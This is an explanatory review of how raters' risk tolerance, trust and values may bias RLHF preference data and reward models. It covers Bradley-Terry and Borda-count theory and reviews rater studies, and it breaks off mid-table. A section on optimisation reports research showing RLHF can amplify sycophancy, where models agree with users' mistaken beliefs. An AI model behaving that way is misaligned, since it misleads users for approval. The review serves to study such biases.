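# How raters' risk tolerance, trust and other stable traits affect preference data

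## Preference labels and the people who give them

Before releasing a language model, a company usually adjusts its behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters read a question and two possible answers and pick the better one, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Raters differ in age, schooling and nationality, but also in temperament, such as how readily they take risks and whether they expect strangers to be honest or to cheat them. If temperament affects which answer a rater picks, a model trained on those picks could acquire the raters' leanings. Researchers have studied raters' demographics far more than their psychology, so there is little direct evidence on risk tolerance and trust, and much of the argument has to rely on evidence from related fields.

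### How a choice becomes training data

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences from people and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they fine-tune the first model so that its responses score higher.

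Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives a real example from PRISM, a public data set of people's feedback on many language models. Someone had asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A preference label records the prompt, the response that won and the response that lost, but not the reason for the choice. Ramaphosa was the right name, but the winning answer was also longer and more careful, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities the rater cared about.

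To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance that a rater prefers a is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training goes from labels to scores. The developer looks for the reward model that makes the observed choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters choose a, the fitted difference is close to 1.

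The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise preference labels cannot determine the absolute level of a score. A rater's tendency to like everything a little more than other people do therefore doesn't affect which response they choose. A trait can change the label only if it changes how much the rater values one response relative to the other.

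The formula also has no term for the rater. If 73 raters firmly want a and 27 firmly want b, the fitted difference is the same as if all 100 leaned mildly towards a. Whatever divides the two camps is a hidden variable: it affects the labels, but the reward model has no access to it. (In theory the fitted scores then rank responses much as a Borda count would, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others.)

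In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model but relies on the same labels. Preference training is now only part of fine-tuning. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which uses example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference labels now mostly cover style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Two raters can disagree about these without either being wrong, so this is where temperament is most likely to affect the labels.

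### What a disposition is

A disposition is a psychological trait that stays fairly stable in a person over months or years. A rater might be a 45-year-old British woman who thinks chatbots should keep out of medicine, slept badly last night, and has avoided gambles all her adult life. Her age, sex and nationality are demographic categories. Her view of medical chatbots is an opinion, because it concerns one subject and a good argument might change it. Her tiredness is a passing state that could affect her labels today and be gone tomorrow. Only her long-standing avoidance of gambles is a disposition, and it would show in her decisions about money, travel and work, and perhaps in her labels.

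Demographic categories are easy to record, but they are poor proxies for dispositions. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 3,235 people in the United Kingdom and Japan. On a seven-point question about whether most people can be trusted, the British averaged 3.52 and the Japanese 3.12. That gap is only about a quarter of the standard deviation within either country, so two people from the same country will often differ by much more. The two countries did not differ detectably in willingness to take risks. A company that balanced its numbers of British and Japanese raters would therefore do little to balance their trust or risk tolerance.

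### Measuring risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept uncertain or possibly bad outcomes for a possible gain. Psychologists mostly measure it through self-report. In the General Risk Question, which several large surveys use, people rate from 0 to 10 whether they are "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid them. Economists have preferred to observe people's choices. A participant might choose repeatedly between £5 for certain and a coin toss for £12, and the measure is how often they gamble. Lottery choices seemed like stronger evidence for a long time because they often involve real money.

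Behavioural tasks such as lotteries give much less stable measures of risk preference than self-reports do. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents who had answered more than once. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Self-reports were only somewhat less stable than the major personality traits. People do change, though. The correlation between earlier and later answers fell as the interval grew, and it was highest in middle age.

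Self-reports and behavioural tasks also hardly agree. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average correlation between them at around 0.1 or below. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* repeats a common rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so noise in the tasks does not seem to explain the weak agreement. The measures may capture different things. A finding about how "risk-averse raters" label therefore means little without knowing how the researchers measured risk aversion.

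A single question about risk does better than a choice with money on it, apparently because the answer roughly summarizes many real decisions, while a lottery task captures one artificial situation. In *How People Know Their Risk Preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) put the General Risk Question to 3,493 people in Germany and then asked what they had been thinking of. They mostly recalled things they had done in investing, relationships, driving and cycling, and their careers. Gambling came up far less often, with 119 mentions against 771 for investments. Other people who read only these short explanations could guess the writers' scores to some extent (a correlation of 0.27).

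That is a good reason to prefer the self-report for measuring a disposition, but it gives less reason to expect the self-report to predict labels. The respondents in Arslan and colleagues' study thought about risks they had taken themselves, whereas a rater comparing two answers to a stranger's medical question takes no personal risk.

Rolison (2023), in *The Psychological Drivers of Self-Reported Risk Preference*, uses a model in which a person's willingness to do something depends on the benefit they expect, the risk they perceive, and the weight they give that risk. Only the weight is risk tolerance. A nurse and an accountant who are equally tolerant of risk might still choose different answers about a painkiller because the nurse knows the drug is fairly safe. A study of raters that does not measure how dangerous each answer seemed to them would confuse perceived risk with risk tolerance.

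### Measuring interpersonal trust

Interpersonal trust is the general expectation that other people are honest and well-meaning. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) summarises an influential model from organisational psychology that separates this readiness to trust from a judgment about a particular person's ability, integrity and goodwill. The readiness to trust is the disposition, since it belongs to the person who trusts, whoever the other party is.

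The most common measure of trust is a survey question, used in the United States since 1972, that asks whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful in dealing with them. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews the objections to it, one of which bears directly on raters. The question makes respondents choose between a judgment of other people and a statement about their own caution, although someone can think well of people and still be cautious. An answer of "can't be too careful" may then reflect low risk tolerance as much as low trust, and a researcher who used only this question could mistake one trait for the other. Longer scales avoid the forced choice by asking how much respondents agree with several statements, such as that most people would take advantage of you if they could.

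Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour, using the trust game. One player receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to send to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player may then return some of the money or keep it all. The amount the first player sends is the measure of trust, since a selfish player who expected nothing back would send nothing.

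Many players are not selfish, which makes the trust game a less reliable measure of trust. In one experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe, first players sent an average of $5.97 in the ordinary game and $3.63 in a version where the second player could return nothing. More than half of the apparent trust could therefore have been generosity. Attitudes to risk also affect the measure, but experiments disagree about how. Some found that people were warier of being let down by a person than of losing an equivalent bet. Another found the opposite. When the chance of success was 46%, 54% of participants trusted a person and only 29% took the matching lottery.

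Researchers still dispute whether the game and the survey question measure the same trait. Several studies in the review found no link between the survey answer and the amount sent, but *Trusting the trust game* found a positive one in a representative sample of 1,052 people in the United Kingdom. An experiment with Chicago students, discussed in *Trust and cooperative behavior*, may explain the difference. Senders' survey answers correlated with what they expected to get back, while the amount they sent also depended on their generosity and their attitude to risk. If interpersonal trust means an expectation about people, the survey question is then the closer measure, despite its faults.

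Survey answers about trust are also steadier than choices in trust games. Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*, had people play 16 trust games in each of ten sessions over three weeks and answer three survey questions about trust at the start and end. Among the 154 participants analysed, the two sets of survey answers correlated at 0.62, while lasting differences between people accounted for 11% of the variation in game choices. That 11% applies to single choices, and an average over many games would be more dependable. The players also knew that their partners were computer programs. Three weeks is a short time, and the evidence over longer periods comes from surveys. *How persistent is generalised trust*, an analysis of a large British panel, found that trust was relatively stable over the life course and that most changes in it were temporary.

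### Trust in people and trust in AI

Trust in people is a poor proxy for trust in AI, because the two differ when researchers measure both. Trust in AI is the expectation that AI systems are accurate or well-meaning, and it might seem the more relevant trait because raters read text from a machine. Researchers measure it with instruments similar to those for trust in people. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), for example, participants said how far they trusted an AI system and then played a trust game with it as the second player.

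Pickering and colleagues found a modest positive link between trust in people and trust in AI in both Britain and Japan. With demographics and other forms of trust held constant, those at the top of a seven-point scale of trust in people scored about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale of trust in AI than those at the bottom. The national averages showed the opposite pattern, with the British trusting people more than the Japanese did but trusting AI much less. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed 923 people in Switzerland and found a small negative link. They had predicted this because they reasoned that people who think well of human beings are less keen to see machines replace them. Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are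 not associated*, found almost no correlation in a sample of 90 young men. The two larger surveys deserve more weight than this small, narrow sample, but their results differ on whether the link is positive or negative.

Trust in AI also has more than one dimension. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that trust and distrust formed separate factors. The Swiss data fit this finding, since people with more trust in others scored slightly lower on both trust in AI and distrust of it. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two scores would have moved in opposite directions.

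So a result about raters who trust AI does not carry over to raters who trust people. Interpersonal trust may still affect labelling, because a person who generally takes others at their word may also trust any confident statement, whether a person or a model produced it. Researchers cannot test this with a survey of attitudes to AI.

### From a trait to a model

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. One response gives the usual dose and says to take it with food. The other says that ibuprofen may help, lists conditions and medicines that could make it unsafe, and suggests asking a pharmacist first. Two raters may estimate the same chance of harm and still prefer different responses. A cautious rater picks the hedged one because they think of the rare user with a kidney problem, while a more risk-tolerant rater thinks of the many users who only wanted the dose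 and picks the direct one.

Suppose a user asks why a local factory closed, and the response gives a definite cause and date without a source. A trusting rater believes the explanation and prefers it to a vaguer response, while a distrustful rater wonders where the date came from and rates the response lower.

Both examples are hypotheses, and later sections cover the evidence for and against them. Even the direction of the effects is uncertain. A cautious rater could reject the hedged answer because a user in pain might give up on it and do something worse, and a trusting rater might check facts as carefully as anyone.

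Even if the hypotheses are right, they do not show that raters' dispositions shape a model. Showing that requires separate evidence for each of three links.

For a stable trait to shift preference labels, the choices of raters who differ in that trait must differ in a consistent direction when they compare the same responses.

The second is that the rater pool differs from the target population, the people whose preferences the labels are meant to represent. In an invented example, cautious raters choose the hedged answer 70% of the time and risk-tolerant raters choose it 50% of the time. In a population with equal numbers of each, the hedged answer wins 60% of comparisons, which gives it a score advantage of 0.405 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If four in five raters in the pool are risk-tolerant, it wins 54%, and the advantage shrinks to 0.160. If the pool matched the population, the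 two groups would still choose differently, but their average would match the population's.

The third link is that the shift reaches the model. Fine-tuning can magnify a small difference in scores. At the optimum of the usual training objective, the odds of one response against another are the starting odds multiplied by e^(score difference / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, a score advantage of 0.405 for the hedged answer multiplies its odds by about 58, and an advantage of 0.160 multiplies them by about 5. Training may not reach that optimum in practice, and a reward model fitted to thousands of different prompts may not capture the preference for hedging at all. Measuring how much of the shift survives requires comparing models trained on labels from different raters.

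## What happens in theory when a trait is left out of the data

A reward model has to give each response a single score, even when the raters who labeled the data wanted different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which score training then produces. Their result holds for any hidden variable, including risk tolerance and trust, although the paper does not discuss raters' temperament.

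### A model with a hidden variable

In the paper's model, the utility u(a, z) is how much a rater values a response a, where z is everything else that affects the judgment. The reward model has access to a but not to z. The hidden z could be the rater's risk tolerance, the day of the week, or an instruction to judge by harmlessness instead of helpfulness.

A rater chooses whichever response has the higher utility for them and picks at random if the two are equal. Once z is fixed, so is the choice, apart from ties. All the disagreement in the data comes from differences in z:

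P(a preferred to b) = share of labels for which u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share of ties

If 60% of labels come from raters who prefer the hedged answer, the probability of preferring it is 0.6. This probability doesn't reflect how strong the raters' preferences are, because a rater who slightly prefers the hedged answer and one who thinks the direct answer is dangerous each contribute one label.

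### Why the learned score follows a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being the preferred one:

B(a) = average, over all responses b, of P(a preferred to b)

The average includes the response itself, against which it counts as winning half the time.

The proof rests on how training fits the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a win rate for every pair. If the predicted win rate of a response is lower than its actual one, raising its score makes the observed labels more probable, and if the prediction is too high, lowering the score does. Training settles when predicted and actual wins match for every response:

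sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, because every response is compared with the same set. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof in this simple form. The original proof also allows for a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the score of a response that always wins from growing without limit.

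The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. A real reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen, so it relies on features that responses share.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested whether a hidden variable affects a real reward model. They used a public data set in which some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The original prompts showed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained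 only on helpfulness labels did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both kinds of label, with nothing to mark which was which, did so in 25.1%. Mixing the labels clearly affected the scores, but differences in temperament probably divide labels far less sharply than two opposed instructions do.

### Counting raters and averaging utilities

Suppose 60% of raters are cautious and get a utility of 1 from a hedged answer and 0 from a direct one. The other 40% are risk-tolerant and get 0 from the hedged answer and 4 from the direct one. The hedged answer wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But raters value it less on average, since its mean utility is 0.6, against 1.6 for the direct answer.

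If the shares are reversed, the direct answer wins 60% of comparisons and the score difference becomes −0.41. The answers and each kind of rater's opinion of them stay the same, so the change comes entirely from the mix of raters. Mean utility favours the direct answer in both pools.

In a similar example from the paper, a chatbot advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their labels teaches the model to leave the grants out. This saves the majority a little reading, but the low-income minority may never learn how they could afford college.

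Mean utility may not be the right standard, though. It lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. It also assumes that a 4 from one person and a 1 from another are on the same scale. The Borda count avoids both problems by replacing each rater's utilities with ranks. A response's Borda count is its average percentile across the raters' rankings.

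No training method can recover mean utility from such labels in every case. Suppose the risk-tolerant raters in the first example had valued the direct answer at 1 instead of 4. The direct answer's mean utility would fall to 0.4, below the hedged answer's 0.6. Every label would stay the same, so a developer with only the labels could not tell the two situations apart.

The two rankings agree under some conditions, such as when the hidden variable acts like random noise drawn independently for each response from the same distribution. A trait that affects how raters value hedging does not meet this condition, because it changes the value of all hedged answers together and leaves other answers unchanged. The rankings may still agree in a particular case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

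### A third response can change the winner

With three responses, the one with the highest mean utility may not rank first even if a majority prefers it. The numbers below come from an abstract example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, but the groups and responses are invented.

| Group | Share of raters | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-tolerant | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
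| Cautious | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Very cautious | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean utility | | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The direct answer beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons and has by far the highest mean utility. The hedged answer still gets the highest score because it beats the refusal 90% of the time. If the developer had left refusals out of the comparisons, the direct answer would have come first. The ranking therefore depends on both who the raters are and which responses they see.

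The Borda count tends to favour responses that few people dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this is one reason some models feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. A cautious model is therefore weak evidence that its raters were cautious. In the table, the hedged answer wins even though most raters are risk-tolerant.

Averaging can also produce scores that suit nobody. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives an example in which two people with different tastes compare cups of coffee at different temperatures, and the data do not record who made which choice. A reward model that assumes a single rater captures neither person's preferences.

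### Raters who waver

The discussion so far has assumed that each rater is perfectly consistent. Real raters sometimes answer the same comparison differently, though probably less often when their preference is stronger. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, so the labels carry some information about strength of preference.

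This assumption reverses the result of the first example. A cautious rater, for whom the gap is 1, now chooses the hedged answer 73% of the time. A risk-tolerant rater, for whom the gap is 4, chooses the direct answer 98% of the time. The hedged answer wins only about 45% of comparisons overall, so the direct answer gets the higher score, which matches the ranking by mean utility. If all the raters were three times as decisive, with gaps of 3 and 12, the hedged answer would win 57% of comparisons and lead again. The mix of raters affects the score in every version, but which answer scores higher depends partly on how consistent the raters are.

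How often a rater wavers between two responses shows only part of how strongly they prefer one, because the logistic curve flattens out. With a utility gap of 4, the rater already chooses the better response 98% of the time, so a gap of 40 could add no more than two percentage points. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the best achievable mean utility by the mean utility that a method reaches. Suppose that raters choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is as large as possible. If each rater gives one label and there are many possible responses, then for any method there are cases where the best achievable mean utility is about 2.5 times what the method reaches. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the worst case is higher than that but at most about 6.4 times.

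The worst case can be much worse with the usual penalty. This happens when raters mostly compared responses that the starting model rarely produces, because the scores of the model's common responses then depend on how they did against rare ones. These cases were constructed to make the method fail, so they do not show how much a typical model loses.

### Which traits reach the labels

The examples above simply gave cautious and risk-tolerant raters different preferences. A slightly more detailed model shows what a trait has to do to affect a preference label:

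u = quality + severity + β × z × x

Quality is the value that all raters see in a response. Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. The last term is a trait-by-response interaction. In it, z is the rater's trait, such as caution, measured in standard deviations from the target population's mean. The feature x is a property of the response, such as how much it hedges, and β is how strongly the trait raises the value the rater places on that feature.

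When one rater compares responses a and b, the difference in utility is

u(a) − u(b) = quality(a) − quality(b) + β × z × (x(a) − x(b))

A rater's severity cancels out when two responses are compared because it shifts both scores by the same amount. The interaction between the rater's trait and hedging remains unless both responses hedge equally, so a trait can matter for some pairs but not others.

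The interaction biases the pool as a whole only if the raters' average caution differs from the population's. A pool that is more cautious than the population gives hedging too much weight, and a less cautious pool gives it too little.

Let β be 0.5, let one response hedge by one unit more than the other, and let the pool's mean caution be 0.6 above the population's. The average rater is then more cautious than about 73% of the population, if the trait follows a normal distribution. The extra weight on the hedged answer is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3. Two responses that would divide the population evenly now divide the pool about 57 to 43. (This treats all raters as having the pool's mean caution, but letting them vary by a standard deviation of 1 barely changes the result.)

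With the same β, a smaller gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, like the one in trust between Britain and Japan, would produce a split of 53 to 47. However, the value of β is invented, and only a study that measures a trait and collects preference labels from the same people can estimate it.

Liu and colleagues describe a general version with many traits and many features, in which a table of coefficients replaces the single β. Fitting it requires information about each rater. Without that information, training still finds a weight for hedging, but nobody can tell from the labels whether the weight reflects what the whole population wants or the rater pool's unusual caution.

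A trait could also affect how consistently a rater chooses. Liu and colleagues cover models in which all raters share the same underlying scores but follow them more or less closely. This difference cannot reverse a majority, since every group favors the same answer. It can affect which answer wins when groups disagree. Suppose half the raters are cautious and choose the hedged answer 90% of the time, while the other half are risk-tolerant and choose the direct answer only 60% of the time. The hedged answer wins 65% of comparisons because the cautious raters choose more consistently.

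Collecting more labels from the same pool of raters does not remove the bias. With 100 independent labels, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about five percentage points, so a true rate of 57% could easily look like an even split. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to half a point, but the estimate is still biased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about passing states such as stress.

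### When severity comes back

A rater's severity cancels out only when the same rater judges both responses. Some data sets start from ratings, which a developer then turns into pairs. Suppose a lenient rater would give response A 4 points and response B 5, while a strict rater would give them 2 and 3. Both think B is better. But if the lenient rater scored only A and the strict rater scored only B, the resulting pair would show A winning by 4 to 3.

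If responses are assigned to raters at random, these errors go in both directions and mostly add noise. They become a bias if lenient raters score more responses of one kind, for example because a company hired them later and they mainly saw a newer model's output. A trait that makes raters lenient could then affect the reward model without changing which response any rater thinks is better.

Severity can affect preference data even when the same rater scores both responses. A lenient rater may give two good responses the top mark even though one is better. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a data set of questions about mental healthcare, experts scored the possible answers. The researchers turned any difference in score into a preference and dropped ties. Under such a rule, raters who crowd their scores at one end of the scale contribute fewer pairs, so the other raters count for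 more. The researchers included parameters for individual experts in their model, partly because some experts may be stricter than others.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two methods. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also chose between pairs of them. The experts agreed more in their choices than in their ratings, scoring 0.795 and 0.697 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Choices still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Severity alone cannot explain the difference, because the measure uses only each expert's ranking of the paintings, and a constant shift in scores does not change that ranking. A five-point scale produces many ties, which may be part of the reason. The study covered only images, so agreement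 about text could differ.

Ratings have one advantage over choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to raters' utilities by ordinary least squares recovers the mean utility of each response, even when hidden variables affect those utilities. But real ratings only approximate utilities, and they also reflect each rater's severity. Choices remove the effect of severity but lose much of the information about how strongly people feel.

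### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

The 57-to-43 split corresponds to a score advantage of 0.3 for the hedged answer. With a penalty strength of 0.1, optimal fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the hedged answer over the direct one by about 20. If these are the only two responses, a model that starts out hedging half the time ends up hedging 95% of the time, and one that starts at 5% ends up at 51%. With a penalty strength of 1 and an even start, the trained model would reproduce the raters' 57-to-43 split.

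Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of raters prefer one response, a model trained to maximise the score without any penalty will give that response every time. This happens even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. The composition of the rater pool is therefore especially important for close decisions, where a few percentage points can change which response the majority prefers.

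Real responses differ in many ways at once, so a feature that raters like does not always become more common. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by e^(score / penalty strength), up to a common factor. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a feature becomes more common exactly when, among the responses the starting model would produce, those with the feature have a larger average multiplier than those without it. When optimisation is weak, this means having a higher average score. When it is strong, a few responses with very high scores can largely determine the average multiplier. Hedging could then spread even if hedged answers scored lower on average, provided the highest-scoring answers were hedged.

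Their paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

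They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N). As the number of answers grew, sycophancy became more frequent on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less frequent on the others.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of a bias may hardly matter. Suppose half of a model's answers are hedged, all are otherwise equally good, and the reward model gives hedged answers a tiny advantage. The highest-scoring of four answers will be hedged about 94% of the time, since it is direct only if all four are direct. In practice, other differences in quality would often outweigh a tiny advantage.

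The experiments on sycophancy support the claim that biased scores lead to biased behaviour. They do not show that raters' dispositions caused the bias, because Shapira and colleagues did not study the raters. The researchers suggest that raters may like a supportive tone, or may share the user's misconception and so prefer the answer that agrees with it. The mathematical results also assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The same mechanism strengthens preferences that the target population does hold, so a large change in behaviour does not by itself show that the pool of raters is biased.

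### Raters who gain by misreporting

Everything so far assumes that raters choose the response they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues note, from the literature on voting, that a Borda count may give raters a reason to choose a response they don't prefer.

In the table of three responses, for example, the risk-tolerant raters want the direct answer to come first, but the hedged answer has the higher Borda count, 0.60 to 0.57. Suppose a third of these raters, or 20% of the whole pool, falsely choose the refusal, the response they like least, whenever they compare it with the hedged answer. The hedged answer then beats the refusal only 70% of the time and its Borda count falls to 0.53, so the direct answer takes first place.

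*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately before combining them. It proves that two existing methods of this kind reward misreporting. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that actually matters to nobody.

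Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any method that always makes honesty a rater's best policy can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible mean utility, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the classic theorem that a voting rule no voter can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

One proposed compromise uses the median of the raters' estimated preferences. A rater who already cares more about hedging than the median rater gains little by exaggerating, because that doesn't move the median. Under further assumptions, this removes most of the incentive to misreport. It would not correct for a pool of raters who report honestly but are more cautious than the population, because the pool's median rater is also too cautious.

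These proofs do not address how often raters misreport on purpose. To do so, a rater would have to care how the finished model behaves and have some idea of how others label, and many people paid by the task may have neither. Deliberate misreporting is also hard to distinguish from a trait, because a moderately cautious rater who exaggerates can produce the same labels as a very cautious rater who is honest. Telling them apart would require a separate measure of caution.

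## Studies that measured raters' psychology alongside their judgments

Few researchers have given the same people both a psychological questionnaire and text to judge. The main studies measured moral values, empathy and broad personality traits. None measured general risk tolerance or used a full scale of interpersonal trust. Their results still give a rough idea of how much a stable trait might affect judgments.

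### Values, morals and ratings of harm

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people in the United States each score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, producing 15,000 ratings. A language model wrote more than 62,000 candidate prompts, from innocent to plainly dangerous. The researchers took most of their 150 from the middle of that range, where they expected people to disagree. One prompt asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Raters imagined an AI assistant giving a helpful and accurate answer, then scored the potential harm from 0, for a question about today's weather, to 100, for a request for help with child trafficking.

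Before rating, participants answered 60 questions about their values, moral beliefs, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. The moral questions came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The answers produced 21 overlapping scores, which the researchers condensed into three broad factors. One contrasts power and authority with concern for people in general. Another combines empathy and imagination with moral concern about harm and fairness. The third contrasts tradition and purity with pleasure and excitement. Li and colleagues call these factors "weakly interpretable", so a high score on one does not describe a recognisable kind of person.

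Together, the three factors and ten background variables, such as age, education and politics, accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Letting these variables interact, so that politics could matter more for some raters than for others, raised the figure to 6.9%. The content of the prompts alone accounted for 27%.

Most of the strongest predictors were not psychological. People who had seen more abuse online and more frequent social media users gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Values, morals and empathy must therefore account for less than 2.3%. Some of that share appeared only in combination with other variables. For example, the factor for empathy and moral concern was more strongly linked to ratings among more educated raters.

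### What a small share of variance means

Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. If traits account for 2.3% of it, predictions that use the traits have squared errors 2.3% smaller than predictions that ignore them. Suppose, for illustration, that harm ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. Someone who guessed the average every time would typically be off by 30 points, and knowing all 13 facts about each rater would reduce that only to about 29.6, so the traits barely help predict a single rating.

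These traits could still affect the average rating of a whole pool. A share of variance is the square of a correlation, so 2.3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. If a pool's mean were one standard deviation above the population's on the mix of traits that best predicts harm scores, its mean rating would be about 0.15 standard deviations higher, or about 4.6 points, regardless of the pool's size.

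A shift of 4.6 points matters mainly for prompts near the cutoff. If a company blocks prompts with an average score above 50, the shift gets a prompt blocked that the population would score at 48. A prompt at 20 moves to about 25 and is still allowed, and one at 80 moves to about 85 and is still blocked. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts on purpose, so close decisions are more common in their data than in ordinary use.

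A gap of one standard deviation between a pool and a population is also large, because the average rater would score higher on the mix of traits than 84% of the population. A gap of a quarter of a standard deviation would move the mean rating by only 1.1 points.

The share is also small because a trait has one value per rater, so by itself it can only account for differences between raters' average scores. It cannot explain why a question about weapons is rated differently from one about the weather, or why a rater reacts unusually to a single prompt. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation in their data comes from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain.

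This limit makes it harder to tell whether the 2.3% is real. If differences between raters' averages make up a fifth of all the variance, the 13 variables account for about 12% of those differences. An ordinary regression with 13 irrelevant variables and 100 people would account for about 13% by chance (13 divided by 99). If the differences make up only a tenth of the variance, the variables account for 23% of them, well above the chance level. The 6.9% is more doubtful, because the 13 variables also form 78 pairs. That gave the researchers 91 possible predictors for 100 people, and their method kept the 24 that worked best.

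Li and colleagues argue that the traits carry a systematic signal, because adding them improved the model's fit even after a penalty for extra predictors. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model with traits accounted for differences between prompts but not for each rater's tendency to score high or low. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one person almost like ratings from 150 people with the same traits. A better test would be to fit the model on some raters and see whether it predicts the average scores of others.

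### Why higher ratings need not change choices

Even if the 2.3% is real, it may have little effect on preference labels, because much of it could be severity, which cancels out when one person compares two items. Severity would still affect a safety filter trained directly on the ratings.

Li and colleagues also tested whether rater variables changed the weight of particular prompt features, since such a change could affect choices. Of the 21 significant interactions they list, six involve the psychological factors. The numbers below are the change in the harm rating, in standard deviations, for a rater one standard deviation higher on the factor and a prompt one standard deviation higher on the feature.

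| Psychological factor | Feature of the prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over general concern for people | Sexual content | +0.036 |
| Authority over general concern for people | Harm to children | −0.033 |
| Authority over general concern for people | Justice and fairness | −0.021 |
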